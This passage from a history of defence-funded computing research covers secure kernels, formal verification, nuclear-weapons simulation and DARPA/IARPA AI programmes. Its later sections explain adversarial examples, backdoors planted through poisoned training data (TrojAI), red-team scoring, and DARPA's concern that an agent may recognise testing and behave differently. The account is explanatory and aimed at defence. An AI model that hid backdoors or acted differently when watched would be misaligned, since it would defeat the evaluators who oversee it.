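A kernel needs a precise rule for what to allow, and David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE provided two. In their model, every file has a level L, which is Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, from lowest to highest. Every user has a clearance on the same scale, and a program runs with its user's clearance.

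- **No reading up:** a program may read a file only if L(file) ≤ L(user).
- **No writing down:** a program that has file a open for reading may write to file b only if L(a) ≤ L(b).

Under the first rule, a user with a Secret clearance can read an Unclassified press release and a Secret convoy schedule but not a Top Secret war plan. The same rule already applied to paper documents.

The second rule guards against programs that can't be trusted. Suppose the user opens the schedule in a text editor that a spy has altered to copy whatever it displays into the press release. The first rule does not stop the editor, because it reads nothing above Secret. The second rule does, because the editor would be writing to an Unclassified file while it has a Secret one open. With the schedule open, it can write only to files at Secret or above, including the war plan, which it can't read. The rule holds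 however the spy altered the editor, so nobody has to inspect the program. DARPA's recent AI Forge challenge about AI agents that might leak data between levels of secrecy poses much the same problem.

Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system stays secure in this sense if it starts in a secure state and every change it allows obeys the rules. An engineer could therefore check each kind of change once instead of trying to imagine every attack. Schell told an Air Force audience in 1979 that such proofs made a kernel's design "penetration-proof".

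Real systems needed exceptions. The program that sends documents to the printers has to read Top Secret files and also write to the queue for Unclassified ones. This breaks the second rule, so someone has to show separately that the program never mixes them up. Information could also leak through things that were not files in the model. Many computers block changes to a file while another program is reading it. A Top Secret program can open and close an Unclassified file in a pattern, and an uncleared program can decode the pattern by noting when its own attempts to write to the file fail. Designers found that they could slow these "covert channels" but not remove them all.

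In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory criticized Bell and LaPadula's definition of security. He described a system that responds to any request by downgrading every user and every file to the lowest level. He claimed that one could prove Bell and LaPadula's theorem for this system, even though it would expose every secret it held. Specialists disagree about whether the example refutes the model. If McLean was right, the system is an extreme case of one that passes verification but fails validation.

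### The Orange Book and the demand for proof

Stephen Walker, who had run ARPA's computer security research, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978. Under him the department decided to publish criteria and evaluate the products that computer companies sold to everyone, instead of paying contractors to build special systems. Walker wanted to put the evaluation centre in the civilian National Bureau of Standards, but it went to the NSA. By Walker's account, Admiral Inman of the NSA pounded his desk and said he would go to the president to keep the centre out of the Bureau.

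In August 1983 the Defense Department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. Each evaluation class added to the requirements of the one below. The last column adds up Lipner's yearly figures, which include repeat evaluations of the same product.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (minimal or no protection) | – |
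| C1 | Users can control who uses their files | 1 |
| C2 | Also a log of activity, and no old data left in new files | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels, and limits on reading and writing that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A formal proof that the specification fits the model | 4 |

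The top class required proof because testers can examine only a tiny share of the situations an operating system might encounter, and a malicious user will look for the ones they missed.

This made an academic specialty useful to the military. Program proof, which the department did not invent, was already a focus of academic computer science by 1972, partly because people were unhappy with how the industry developed software. But agencies with an interest in secure computing paid for much of the work on tools. Their grants supported SRI International, a research institute in California, where early projects relied on a theorem prover (a program that constructs or checks mathematical proofs) by Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore. Early security projects also used Donald Good's Gypsy system at the University of Texas. In 1980 Walker said verification was the main technology his office supported.

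Proving code was painfully slow. On one project that used Gypsy, a trained specialist verified two to six lines a day, and fewer than 200 people had the training. SCOMP, a Honeywell system that became the first to earn an A1 rating, had a kernel of about 10,000 lines. At Gypsy's pace, one person would have needed between

10,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 1,700 and 10,000 ÷ 2 = 5,000 working days,

or roughly seven to 20 years, to verify it.

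The Orange Book therefore required an A1 developer to prove only that the specification obeyed the security model, not that the program obeyed the specification. Boyer and Moore called this a "travesty of mathematical proof", because verifying a design does not show that the running program follows it. Peter Neumann of SRI thought the requirement was sensible. He argued that a company would have moved on to a later version before anyone finished proving the code, and that finding flaws in the design brought the quickest benefit. An early draft of the Orange Book included a class A2, which extended the proof to the source code, but the final version mentioned it only as a future possibility.

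### The bank ledger

In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney objected to the emphasis on secrecy. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that researchers had favoured secrecy because the defence establishment needed it. Businesses, they said, had more need of integrity, which means protecting data from improper changes.

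If a bank kept its customer ledger in a Confidential file, the Bell–LaPadula rules would let a clerk with a Confidential clearance steal $10,000 by moving it from a customer's balance to his own. He would be reading and writing a file at his own level, so he would neither read up nor write down. The rules would even let a program with no clearance add entries to the ledger, since that would be writing up.

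Clark and Wilson took their rules from bookkeeping. A clerk may change the ledger only through approved programs, so the computer has to control which user may run which program on which file. A program for transfers takes an amount x from account A and adds it to account B:

(A − x) + (B + x) = A + B

The total can't change, so a clerk can't create money by typing in a new balance. But the clerk in the example could still steal, because his transfer leaves the total unchanged. The bank therefore also requires a second employee to approve the transfer and keeps a record for auditors.

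The military model could be a poor fit even for business secrecy. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash considered a financial analyst who may advise any oil company but not two competing ones. The analyst may start with either company's files, but after reading one set may not read the other. Fixed labels can express the initial choice or the later ban, but not both, because the analyst's rights depend on what he or she has already read.

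Brewer and Nash wrote that military thinking had until recently dominated computer security research in both the US and Britain. Like Clark and Wilson, they were promoting an alternative, but MacKenzie and Pottinger, who were not, also describe Bell–LaPadula as the single dominant model around 1980. The military's researchers at MITRE modelled integrity in the early 1970s, but it never got as much attention as secrecy. Clark and Wilson's paper drew attention to integrity, and a workshop on the subject followed within about six months.

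### Few buyers at the top

The Orange Book's sponsors expected companies to start at class C2 and work their way up, but hardly any did. Honeywell's SCOMP sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3, so the company gave up on formal proofs for that version. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s working on an A1 kernel for its VAX computers. The kernel did well in outside trials, but Digital then cancelled it in 1990.

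Lipner, who made that decision, judged that too few customers would pay for it. Export controls would have hindered sales even to NATO allies, and customers were moving from shared machines to workstations. Government buyers often asked for strong security and then waived the requirement. Computers were also joining networks, but Schaefer points out in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes applied explicitly to standalone systems.

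Lipner concludes that the Orange Book diverted researchers into "blind alleys", including formal models of controls that customers did not want. He was criticising a programme he had helped to start as a member of the Anderson panel, although his conclusion also fits his decision to cancel the VAX kernel. The evaluation figures support him, since 61 of 76 evaluations were in classes C1 to B1, which did not require a formal model. He credits the Orange Book with making companies more aware of security, but isn't sure whether they would have added the basic features of class C2 without it. The Defense Department evidently had more influence over what researchers studied than over what computer companies sold.

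### From A1 to seL4 and HACMS

The NSA's evaluation centre endorsed three sets of verification tools, but the endorsement did them some harm. Developers had to convert the tools to run on Multics, a shared mainframe system, just as other people were moving to individual machines. Export controls then limited who could use them. Walker complained that the centre had "basically submerged" the technology without advancing it. None of the three is in common use today, but ACL2, the successor to the Boyer–Moore prover, is still in use, and chip makers have used it to check arithmetic circuits. MacKenzie and Pottinger found that verification was no more common in computer security in the mid-1990s than ten years before. They hoped that verification skills would be used in safety-critical systems such as aircraft.

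In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, completed the kind of code proof that A1 had left out. They proved that the C code of an operating-system kernel called seL4, about 8,700 lines, does what its specification requires. The verification took 20 person-years, including the development of tools for the proof. At fewer than two lines per person per working day, this was no faster than the Gypsy specialists. AI-written proofs are now reducing the work that such verification takes.

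seL4 resembles what Schell wanted, a small kernel that keeps untrusted software under control. But its developers used Isabelle, a theorem prover from European universities that was never among the endorsed tools. The Defense Department's research therefore seems to have contributed more to the problem and the general design than to the software that eventually solved it.

DARPA then adopted the approach for its four-and-a-half-year High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Booz Allen's *The Math That Makes Technology Trustworthy*, a contractor's account, reports that HACMS used seL4 on unmanned military platforms. Kathleen Fisher, a former DARPA manager, told Big Think how the programme's methods protected a Boeing Little Bird helicopter from a red team. Engineers prove a thin base of code correct and run ordinary software on top, where its faults can't affect the rest of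 the system. By the Anderson panel's reasoning, the red team's failure is weak evidence of security by itself. The proof is stronger evidence, but only for the properties the engineers chose to prove.

The Defense Department's idea of security had broadened since the Orange Book because the department had a different kind of machine to protect. A helicopter's operators need to know that nobody else can take over the controls, which is closer to Clark and Wilson's idea of integrity than to keeping secrets.

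DARPA has continued to fund formal methods. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* describes PROVERS, a newer programme that tries to make them accessible to non-specialist engineers. Fisher moved to RAND, and The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* introduced her as the next head of ARIA, a British research agency with its own programme on mathematical guarantees for AI.

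## Computational science and the nuclear weapons laboratories

Computational science uses computers to study systems that are too complicated to work out on paper, and often too fast or too dangerous to study by experiment. Los Alamos has depended on it since the 1940s, and Livermore, the other laboratory that designs US nuclear weapons, has depended on it since opening in 1952. Until 1992, both could settle an important question by exploding a weapon underground. After the tests stopped, they had to work out how far to trust a simulation that they could never check with a full-scale test. They treated this as a research problem and paid universities to work on unclassified versions of it.

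### The Monte Carlo method

In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was recovering from an illness and trying to calculate the odds of winning a game of solitaire. He wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out the cards a hundred times and count the wins (Eckhardt, 1987). Ulam realized that the new electronic computers made this kind of sampling practical for serious problems, and he discussed the idea with John von Neumann, a consultant to Los Alamos.

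The problem that interested Los Alamos was the behaviour of neutrons in an exploding bomb. A neutron may escape, bounce off a nucleus, disappear into one, or split one and release more neutrons. Physicists could estimate the probability of each event, but they could not solve the equations for every sequence in which the events might occur. The Monte Carlo method follows simulated neutrons one at a time instead. Metropolis (1987), in *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method*, explains how. The computer draws a random number x between 0 and 1 and moves the neutron a distance

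d = −λ ln x,

where λ is the average distance between collisions. If x is 0.5, the neutron travels 0.69λ, and if x is 0.1, it travels 2.3λ. Another random number decides what happens at the collision, and the computer follows any new neutrons in the same way. If their number keeps growing, the bomb has a chain reaction. The random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of neutrons, so an answer ten times as precise takes a hundred times as much work.

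In March 1947, von Neumann sent Los Alamos a detailed plan for a Monte Carlo simulation, and in spring 1948 a team ran a more ambitious version on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope) identifies this as the first computerized Monte Carlo simulation and reports that Klara von Neumann seems to have been mainly responsible for the code. The method let the laboratory compare bomb designs without using up scarce uranium and plutonium.

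Statistical sampling was older than the weapons work, but it had gone out of use because it was so tedious by hand. Enrico Fermi had applied it to neutrons in Rome in the 1930s, using a small adding machine, but never published the work. Los Alamos had an urgent problem that suited the method, access to ENIAC, and staff who promoted the method to other scientists. By mid-1949 there had been a symposium on it in Los Angeles. In 1953 Metropolis and four co-authors published what Gubernatis (2005), in *Marshall Rosenbluth and the Metropolis algorithm*, calls the most widely used Monte Carlo algorithm. People now use Monte Carlo methods in finance, transport and health. This fits Merton's account of how scientists choose problems, in that the bomb supplied the first problem and later users applied the method to problems of their own.

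### The laboratories as customers

The laboratories also bought many of the fastest computers. MacKenzie (1991), in *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, concludes that the laboratories did much to define a supercomputer as the fastest machine of its time for numerical calculation, but had much less influence on how engineers designed one.

Manufacturers could not tune their machines to the laboratories' weapons codes because the codes were secret, so Livermore released the Livermore Loops, a set of short, typical calculations, and manufacturers began to compete on them. According to MacKenzie, the laboratories' experience with one unusual machine, the Control Data STAR-100, led them to commit to gradual improvements on familiar designs rather than to machines with very many processors working in parallel.

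The laboratories reversed that policy in the mid-1990s. Conventional machines were reaching their limits, and the market for personal computers had made small processors cheap, so the laboratories moved their codes to computers with thousands of these processors. Their money helped make such machines much larger, but the consumer market had largely determined which components the machines used.

### ASCI and the end of testing

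The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests. Before then, weapons codes did not need to be very accurate. When a simulation disagreed with a test, designers adjusted numerical "knobs" in the code until the two matched. An adjusted code can reproduce the tests it was fitted to, but that is little evidence that it can predict how a warhead will behave after its metal has corroded or its parts have been replaced. Simulating corrosion and cracks also requires three dimensions, and most codes at the time handled only one or two.

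The Energy Department responded with the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), which began in fiscal 1996 with $85 million. *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009) puts its spending over the first decade at more than $5.2 billion. Livermore estimated that it needed a computer that could perform more than 100 trillion operations a second, over 7,000 times as fast as its best machine. The work was urgent because the scientists who understood the old test data were expected to retire or leave within ten years, and nobody else could judge as well whether a simulation agreed with the data. ASCI reached the target speed in 2005.

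Larzelere had helped to lead ASCI, and Livermore commissioned his history, so his enthusiasm for the programme should be discounted somewhat. Mello (1995), in *Stockpile Stewardship*, was much less impressed by the wider plan for maintaining weapons without tests. He complained that the Energy Department had not asked its outside reviewers which projects were essential, and that many of the reviewers had close ties to the department. In his reading, the reviewers saw "compensation" to the laboratories for the loss of testing as the plan's basic principle. If so, the agenda may have partly reflected the laboratories' need for new work. The technical problem would still have been real, since somebody had to assess the weapons.

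### Checking a simulation

In 1997 ASCI's managers decided that they had spent too little on checking the codes, and added a programme for verification and validation. For a simulation, the specification is a set of governing equations, which describe how the physical system behaves. A program that uses

h = H − ½gt²

to calculate the height of an object dropped from height H passes verification if it solves the equation correctly. It would pass validation for a cannonball but not for a feather, because the equation leaves out air resistance.

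Few weapons equations have exact solutions. The code divides space into a grid of cells and calculates an approximate answer, whose error should shrink as the cells get smaller. For a cell width w, the answer is roughly

f(w) = f₀ + C·wᵖ,

where f₀ is the exact solution of the equations, C is a constant, and p is the order of convergence, which depends on the numerical method. Suppose a code gives 0.9573 on a coarse grid, 0.9685 when the programmer halves the cell width, and 0.9713 after another halving. The answer changed by 0.0112 and then by 0.0028, so

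0.0112 ÷ 0.0028 = 4 = 2², which means p = 2.

The code is converging at second order. Each further halving should divide the remaining error by four, so the answers are heading for

0.9713 + 0.0028 ÷ (2² − 1) ≈ 0.9722.

The result on the finest grid is therefore off by about 0.0009. If the programmer had chosen a second-order method and found p = 1, the likely cause would be a bug or a grid too coarse for the formula to apply. But these checks would not reveal that the equations had left out air resistance.

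The check takes little computer time for a small problem but a great deal for a weapon simulation. Halving the cell width in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many time steps, or about 16 times the work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2002) reports that an early ASCI simulation of a weapon's primary, the first stage of the explosion, took 492 hours on 1,000 processors. Repeating it with cells half as wide would have taken about 11 months on the same processors.

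More than a decade after ASCI began, the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* found that the laboratories did not estimate grid errors in practice. Even the largest computers could not run the best physics models on a fine enough grid. Without those error estimates, scientists may blame the physics for a disagreement caused by the grid and spend years improving the wrong part of the code.

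Programmers can also run the code on a problem with a known answer, or check that a simulated system conserves energy when it should. To validate the code, they compare its results with those of experiments, including some designed for the purpose.

### Five university centres

ASCI's managers wanted academics to help, but most academics could not work on secret weapons problems. So in 1997 the Energy Department chose five universities to simulate unclassified systems of similar difficulty. Stanford worked on gas turbines, Caltech on materials hit by shock waves, Chicago on exploding stars, Utah on fires and explosions, and Illinois on solid rockets. Each centre received about $4 million to $5 million a year for at least five years, plus time on ASCI's computers.

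Gil Weigand, ASCI's first director, gave several reasons for paying universities. The problems were too hard for the laboratories alone, and the laboratories needed recruits. He also wanted to develop "a broad consensus that simulation is an appropriate means" of maintaining confidence in the weapons. This last aim was unusual for a research grant because it assumed the answer to a question the researchers were supposed to investigate. However, the centres published openly, so other scientists could criticize the methods, which they could not do with the weapons codes.

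The money changed how these universities organized research. Physicists, engineers and computer scientists had to build large programs together, and all five universities set up academic programmes in computational simulation. Stanford founded an institute for the subject in 2004. But Dick Watson of Livermore, who helped run the scheme, told Larzelere that the centres were strongly tempted to return to single-discipline work, and that regular reviews brought them back to joint work. The change apparently still depended on the funder's supervision. About 80 outline proposals had competed for the five awards, so the losing teams would be a natural comparison group for measuring ASCI's effect.

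### Margins and uncertainties

Even a well-checked code sometimes gives the wrong answer, and the laboratories needed to know how large the errors could be. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a calculated result may be from the truth and which causes contribute most to the error. A common technique is to run a code many times with slightly different inputs and see how much the output varies.

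The causes of uncertainty matter as well as its size. The National Academies describe two imaginary stockpiles. In one, manufacturing varies, and each weapon independently has a 90% chance of working. In the other, all the weapons are practically identical, and scientists are 90% confident that they all work. Using two weapons from the first stockpile raises the chance that at least one works to

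1 − 0.1² = 99%.

The figure stays at 90% for the second stockpile, because if one weapon fails, they all do. More weapons can't make up for a gap in knowledge that affects all of them.

In 2001 the laboratories began developing a common assessment method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), according to the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005) explains the idea with a petrol engine. A strong enough spark ignites the fuel, and extra energy beyond that point hardly matters. If the spark falls slightly short, the engine may produce nothing. A nuclear weapon has similar thresholds. For example, the primary must release enough energy to ignite the second stage.

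Suppose it must release at least 50 units and the code predicts 60. The margin, M, is 10. The prediction could be 3 units too high and the estimated threshold 1 unit too low, so the uncertainty, U, is 3 + 1 = 4. The ratio is

M/U = 10/4 = 2.5.

In the worst credible case, the primary releases 57 units, 6 more than the 51 it needs. If scientists then find that the uncertainty is twice as large, the ratio of margin to uncertainty falls from 10/4 = 2.5 to 10/8 = 1.25. The weapon hasn't changed, but the worst case now exceeds the threshold by only 2 units. *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2006) requires the ratio to be well above 1 for every critical part of the process.

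The ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) is less objective than it looks. The National Academies found that the laboratories had not agreed on whether U meant one standard deviation or two, so the same weapon could score 2.5 under one convention and 1.25 under the other. Eardley and colleagues add that if large errors are more common than a bell curve implies, the ratio has to be much higher to give the same confidence.

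QMU nevertheless gives the laboratories a way to set priorities. If a ratio is low, they can increase the margin by changing the weapon, or reduce the uncertainty through research. Goodwin and Juzaitis describe a major experiment that managers approved partly because of how much they expected it to reduce the uncertainty at one such threshold. A laboratory's mission could now directly change the order of its problems, because an interesting question about physics could rank below a duller one that had more effect on a low ratio.

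### How far the methods spread

Some of this work reached civilian engineering as software. In the early 1980s, more than ten years before ASCI, Livermore released DYNA3D, a program that simulates how structures respond to forces. Companies now use a commercial version, LS-DYNA, to simulate everything from beer cans to car crashes.

The timing of the standards is another reason not to give ASCI too much credit. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published a guide to verification and validation for fluid simulations in 1998, and Patrick Roache published a textbook on the subject the same year. ASCI is unlikely to have prompted either, since it added its own verification and validation programme only in 1997 and people who simulate airflow around aircraft had their own reasons to worry about grid errors.

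Uncertainty quantification has mixed origins too. In 1979 Michael McKay of Los Alamos and two co-authors published a comparison of ways to choose inputs for a computer code in the statistics journal *Technometrics*. Methods for estimating the risk of rare accidents developed largely around civilian nuclear reactors, and the National Academies thought the weapons laboratories should make more use of them. In 2006 Timothy Trucano and Martin Pilch of Sandia, the weapons programme's engineering laboratory, and three colleagues published a paper in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* on the distinction between calibration, validation and sensitivity analysis, which matters a great deal to anyone who has been adjusting a model's parameters.

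When ASCI's successor announced funding for a new round of university centres in 2006, it explicitly required methods of quantifying uncertainty as well as unclassified applications. Wallstrom notes in *Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties* that QMU has since spread beyond nuclear weapons. The weapons programme thus seems to have enlarged and connected existing lines of research more than it created a new one. Its most distinctive contribution was to demand a stated level of confidence in a whole system that nobody could test.

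### Predicting what nobody may test

It is not clear that anyone can meet that demand. The National Academies observed that comparison with experiment is the only way to measure how far a model departs from reality. But even when a code has matched many experiments, there is no clear way to estimate its error for one that nobody has done. Scientists have to judge whether the new case is close enough to the old ones. Varying the code's inputs can't settle this, because the code may leave out the effect that matters. The weapons codes still had four main adjustable parameters, which stood for the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion.

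Goodwin and Juzaitis, who were senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos, reply that the codes rest on experiment as well as theory. Scientists compare them with the archive of nuclear tests and with new experiments that study parts of the process without causing a nuclear explosion. Livermore and Los Alamos review each other's work, and separate red teams may question anything a design team has done and carry out their own studies. The managers admit that the most daunting problems are the ones nobody has thought of and, judging from history, they expect a major surprise in the stockpile every few years.

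Their reply is convincing for weapons that remain close to tested designs, because the codes then extrapolate less, but it is weaker for large changes. A red team may discover a neglected way for a weapon to fail, but it can't measure the code's error where there are no data. Estimating that error still takes expert judgement, and fewer and fewer of the experts have seen a test. The directors of the three weapons laboratories must tell the government each year whether they think it needs to resume testing, so the system at least allows for the possibility that simulation is not enough.

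### What depends on governing equations

The weapons programme itself now works on machine learning, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *ASC 25 year Accomplishments Report* (2022) has a chapter on the subject. But only some of the programme's methods for checking simulations would work on an AI model such as a chatbot.

Verification in ASCI's sense would not carry over to AI models. Anyone with a copy of a model can calculate its output exactly, but no independent equation defines a truthful or harmless answer. Grid refinement has no equivalent either. A larger model is not a finer approximation to a known equation, so steady improvement with size doesn't imply that the models' answers are approaching the correct ones at a predictable rate.

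AI developers can validate a model without governing equations by comparing its behaviour with what they wanted. They can also run millions of tests, far more than the weapons laboratories can. But they have difficulty drawing conclusions about cases they haven't tested. Energy conservation rules out many possible errors even for a warhead that nobody has exploded, while no comparable law connects a model's answer to one prompt with its answer to another.

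A ratio of margin to uncertainty could make sense for an AI model if developers had a measurable quantity, a threshold and a credible limit on the uncertainty. The limit is the hardest of these to establish, especially when an attacker chooses the inputs. The National Academies' second stockpile also resembles many copies of one model, which share the same flaws, so using one copy to check another may add little protection. An AI company could adopt the laboratories' lists of possible failures, independent red teams and annual letters from directors, none of which require equations.

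## Defence research agencies: from adversarial examples to AI Forge

Defence agencies, like the weapons laboratories, need to know how a system will behave in untested conditions, but they have no governing equations for neural networks. Since 2017, DARPA and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart for the US intelligence agencies, have each funded a series of programmes on this problem. The early programmes each addressed one weakness of neural networks, but AI Forge, which DARPA opened to universities in June 2026, sets problems across much of AI safety.

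### The first four programmes

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy explained a year later how such small changes could matter so much. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight w and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the total by

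ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and ε is 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total moves by about 10.5, although each value changes by less than 1% of its range. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that real networks, though more complicated, behave enough like this sum to have the same weakness.

DARPA's first programme, Explainable AI (XAI), focused on users rather than attackers. It ran from 2017 to 2021 and studied how a system could explain its decisions well enough for people to know when to trust it. Eleven teams built such systems, including some that highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classification, and tested them on thousands of people. The programme's managers reported that people liked having explanations, but that explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard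 enough to need them. The effort of reading an explanation could even make people do worse. Most of these experiments measured whether an explanation helped the user, not whether it was true. DARPA has returned to this difference in AI Forge, where it warns that automated explanations may be "fluent but unfaithful".

Assured Autonomy, announced in 2017, was a programme to find ways to justify relying on vehicles with parts that learn. One test case was a Boeing system that used a neural network to keep an aircraft on the centre line while it taxied. Some of the teams built tools that take a range of inputs and calculate a range containing every output the network could give. For example, if one neuron computes max(0, 2x − 1) and x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 0 and 0.2. The tool repeats this calculation layer by layer. If the final range contains no dangerous steering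 command, no input in the original range can produce one. But the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they include commands the network would never give, and more exact methods take far longer. The tools worked on networks much smaller than a modern language model. Researchers therefore also developed monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs while the vehicle is running.

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, dealt with adversarial examples directly. Researchers at the time kept publishing defences that others soon broke. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and three co-authors broke 13 of them by designing an attack for each. GARD funded theory and a shared testbed where teams could test their defences against strong attacks under the same conditions. It produced public tools for testing defences but no general defence.

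IARPA's TrojAI programme, also from 2019, looked for backdoors. An attacker who tampers with training data can make a model behave normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. For example, a model might classify vehicles correctly but label any truck with a small yellow square on it as an ambulance. NIST trained large collections of models for the programme and, in many rounds, planted backdoors in half of them. It then ran each team's detector on models the team had never seen. Some detectors looked for statistical traces in a model's weights, and others searched for an input pattern that would work as a trigger.

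The best detectors did far better than chance in many rounds. However, searches for triggers also found "natural" ones that nobody had planted, and detectors that analysed weights usually had to learn from clean and poisoned models similar to the suspect one. The rounds also used equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, which made alarms more likely to be correct than they would be in real use. In a NIST round, a detector that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models would be right in nine out of ten alarms. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the same detector would raise about 100 false alarms for every 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be right.

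All four programmes took up problems that others had already identified. Szegedy and Goodfellow studied adversarial examples at Google, and university researchers had described backdoors in neural networks by 2017. The agencies mainly added money, common tests and an insistence that researchers account for attackers.

### What a clean test record can show

A benchmark gives an average score on a fixed set of questions. Even a perfect score is weak evidence for a patron who worries about rare failures. If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs enough tests for that chance to be at most 5%:

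(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

That is about 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure would raise the requirement to roughly 47,400 tests. A flawless result on 1,000 questions shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

The tests also have to be independent of one another, so 30,000 rewordings of 100 questions would not count as 30,000 tests. They have to resemble the situations in which people will use the system. DARPA adds that a capable agent may detect that it is being tested, in which case its results would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

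The calculation looks even worse when there is an attacker, because a system that meets the 1 in 10,000 standard could still fail almost once in every 10,000 attempts. At 1,000 attempts a second, an attacker guessing at random would find a failure in about ten seconds on average, and one who learns from each response could find one sooner. DARPA's newer programmes look for other kinds of evidence.

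### Guarantees, red teams and rules

Through its Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) program, DARPA is looking for mathematics that would extend a test result beyond the questions in the test. The call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), notes that a model can pass a quiz but may answer differently after a simple rewording. It divides the problem into three levels. Researchers should first predict results on specific problems, then on whole classes of problems, and finally work out which model design suits a given class, if possible before anyone trains the model.

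One of the mathematical tools it suggests is Lipschitz continuity, a limit L on how fast a model's output can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Suppose a model scores 0.9 on a tested input, the user needs at least 0.5, and L, the most the score can change per unit of distance between inputs, is 2. Within a distance of 0.2, the score can fall by at most 0.4, so one test covers every input in that neighbourhood. This is easier to apply to images than to language, since adding the word "not" is a tiny change to a sentence by most measures but reverses its meaning.

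At the first level, DARPA requires predictions within 5% of the measured result. This is much weaker than the guarantee in the programme's hypothesis, because a method could predict a model's average score to within 5% and still miss the one input in 10,000 that an attacker needs.

AIQ, which is planned to run until early 2028, could nevertheless change who works on evaluation, because DARPA expected mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists or statisticians to lead the theory teams. DARPA also funds related work by researchers who were already interested in the subject. University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a project with New York University on guaranteeing the robustness and accuracy of language models. One of the project's leaders, Soheil Feizi, had been publishing on provable defences for years.

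SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) tests complete military systems. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most attacks had been demonstrated in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. Nobody knew how well those attacks would work on a moving vehicle outdoors. Bastian's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) makes the same criticism of academic research, much of which studies a model apart from the sensors and software around it, a gap that GARD also left open.

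The plan is for a red team to attack a self-driving ground vehicle and then an autonomous drone, in two nine-month exercises. Its score is

R = 1 ÷ (aP + bT + cC),

where P is the system's performance under attack as a fraction of its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. If an attack slows the vehicle from 10 miles an hour to 6, P is 0.6. With T at 0.5, C at 0.4 and equal weights, R is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Bastian's goal for the last experiment is a 40% improvement, which here would mean 2.8. The team could reach it by making its attacks quicker and cheaper, even if the vehicle lost no more speed. So the score measures progress in red-teaming, and it would take a different measure to show that the vehicle had become safer. Part of the work is classified, which will limit what outside researchers can learn from it.

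CLARA joins machine learning to automated reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from explicit rules. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, DARPA wants this because machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify, which slows its adoption by the military. In a hypothetical medical evacuation system, a neural network might judge from photographs whether a landing site is clear, and written rules would then decide whether a helicopter may land. An engineer could check every step after the network's judgement, but if the network mistook a pond for grass, valid reasoning from the rules would still lead to a bad decision. DARPA's funding and shared benchmarks had earlier helped move the field away from hand-written rules, which CLARA partly revives.

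### Who chose the AI Forge problems

The White House picked the subjects in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA reports that the participants agreed on the challenges, and that it also drew on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan.

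The universities, which are supposed to do the research, do not appear among the workshop's participants. They became involved on 1 June, when DARPA published the challenges and gave them three weeks to describe what they could contribute. Their answers were to inform the call for proposals, but the first list was fixed by then. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) shows that the companies keep a formal role on a scientific advisory board. Matthew Marge manages the programme for DARPA.

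During the cryptography dispute of 1980, Leonard Adleman could turn down the NSA's money because NSF, a civilian agency, would fund him. NSF now co-leads a programme built around national security and welcomes the "use cases surfaced by the intelligence community", though researchers can still seek funding from its other programmes.

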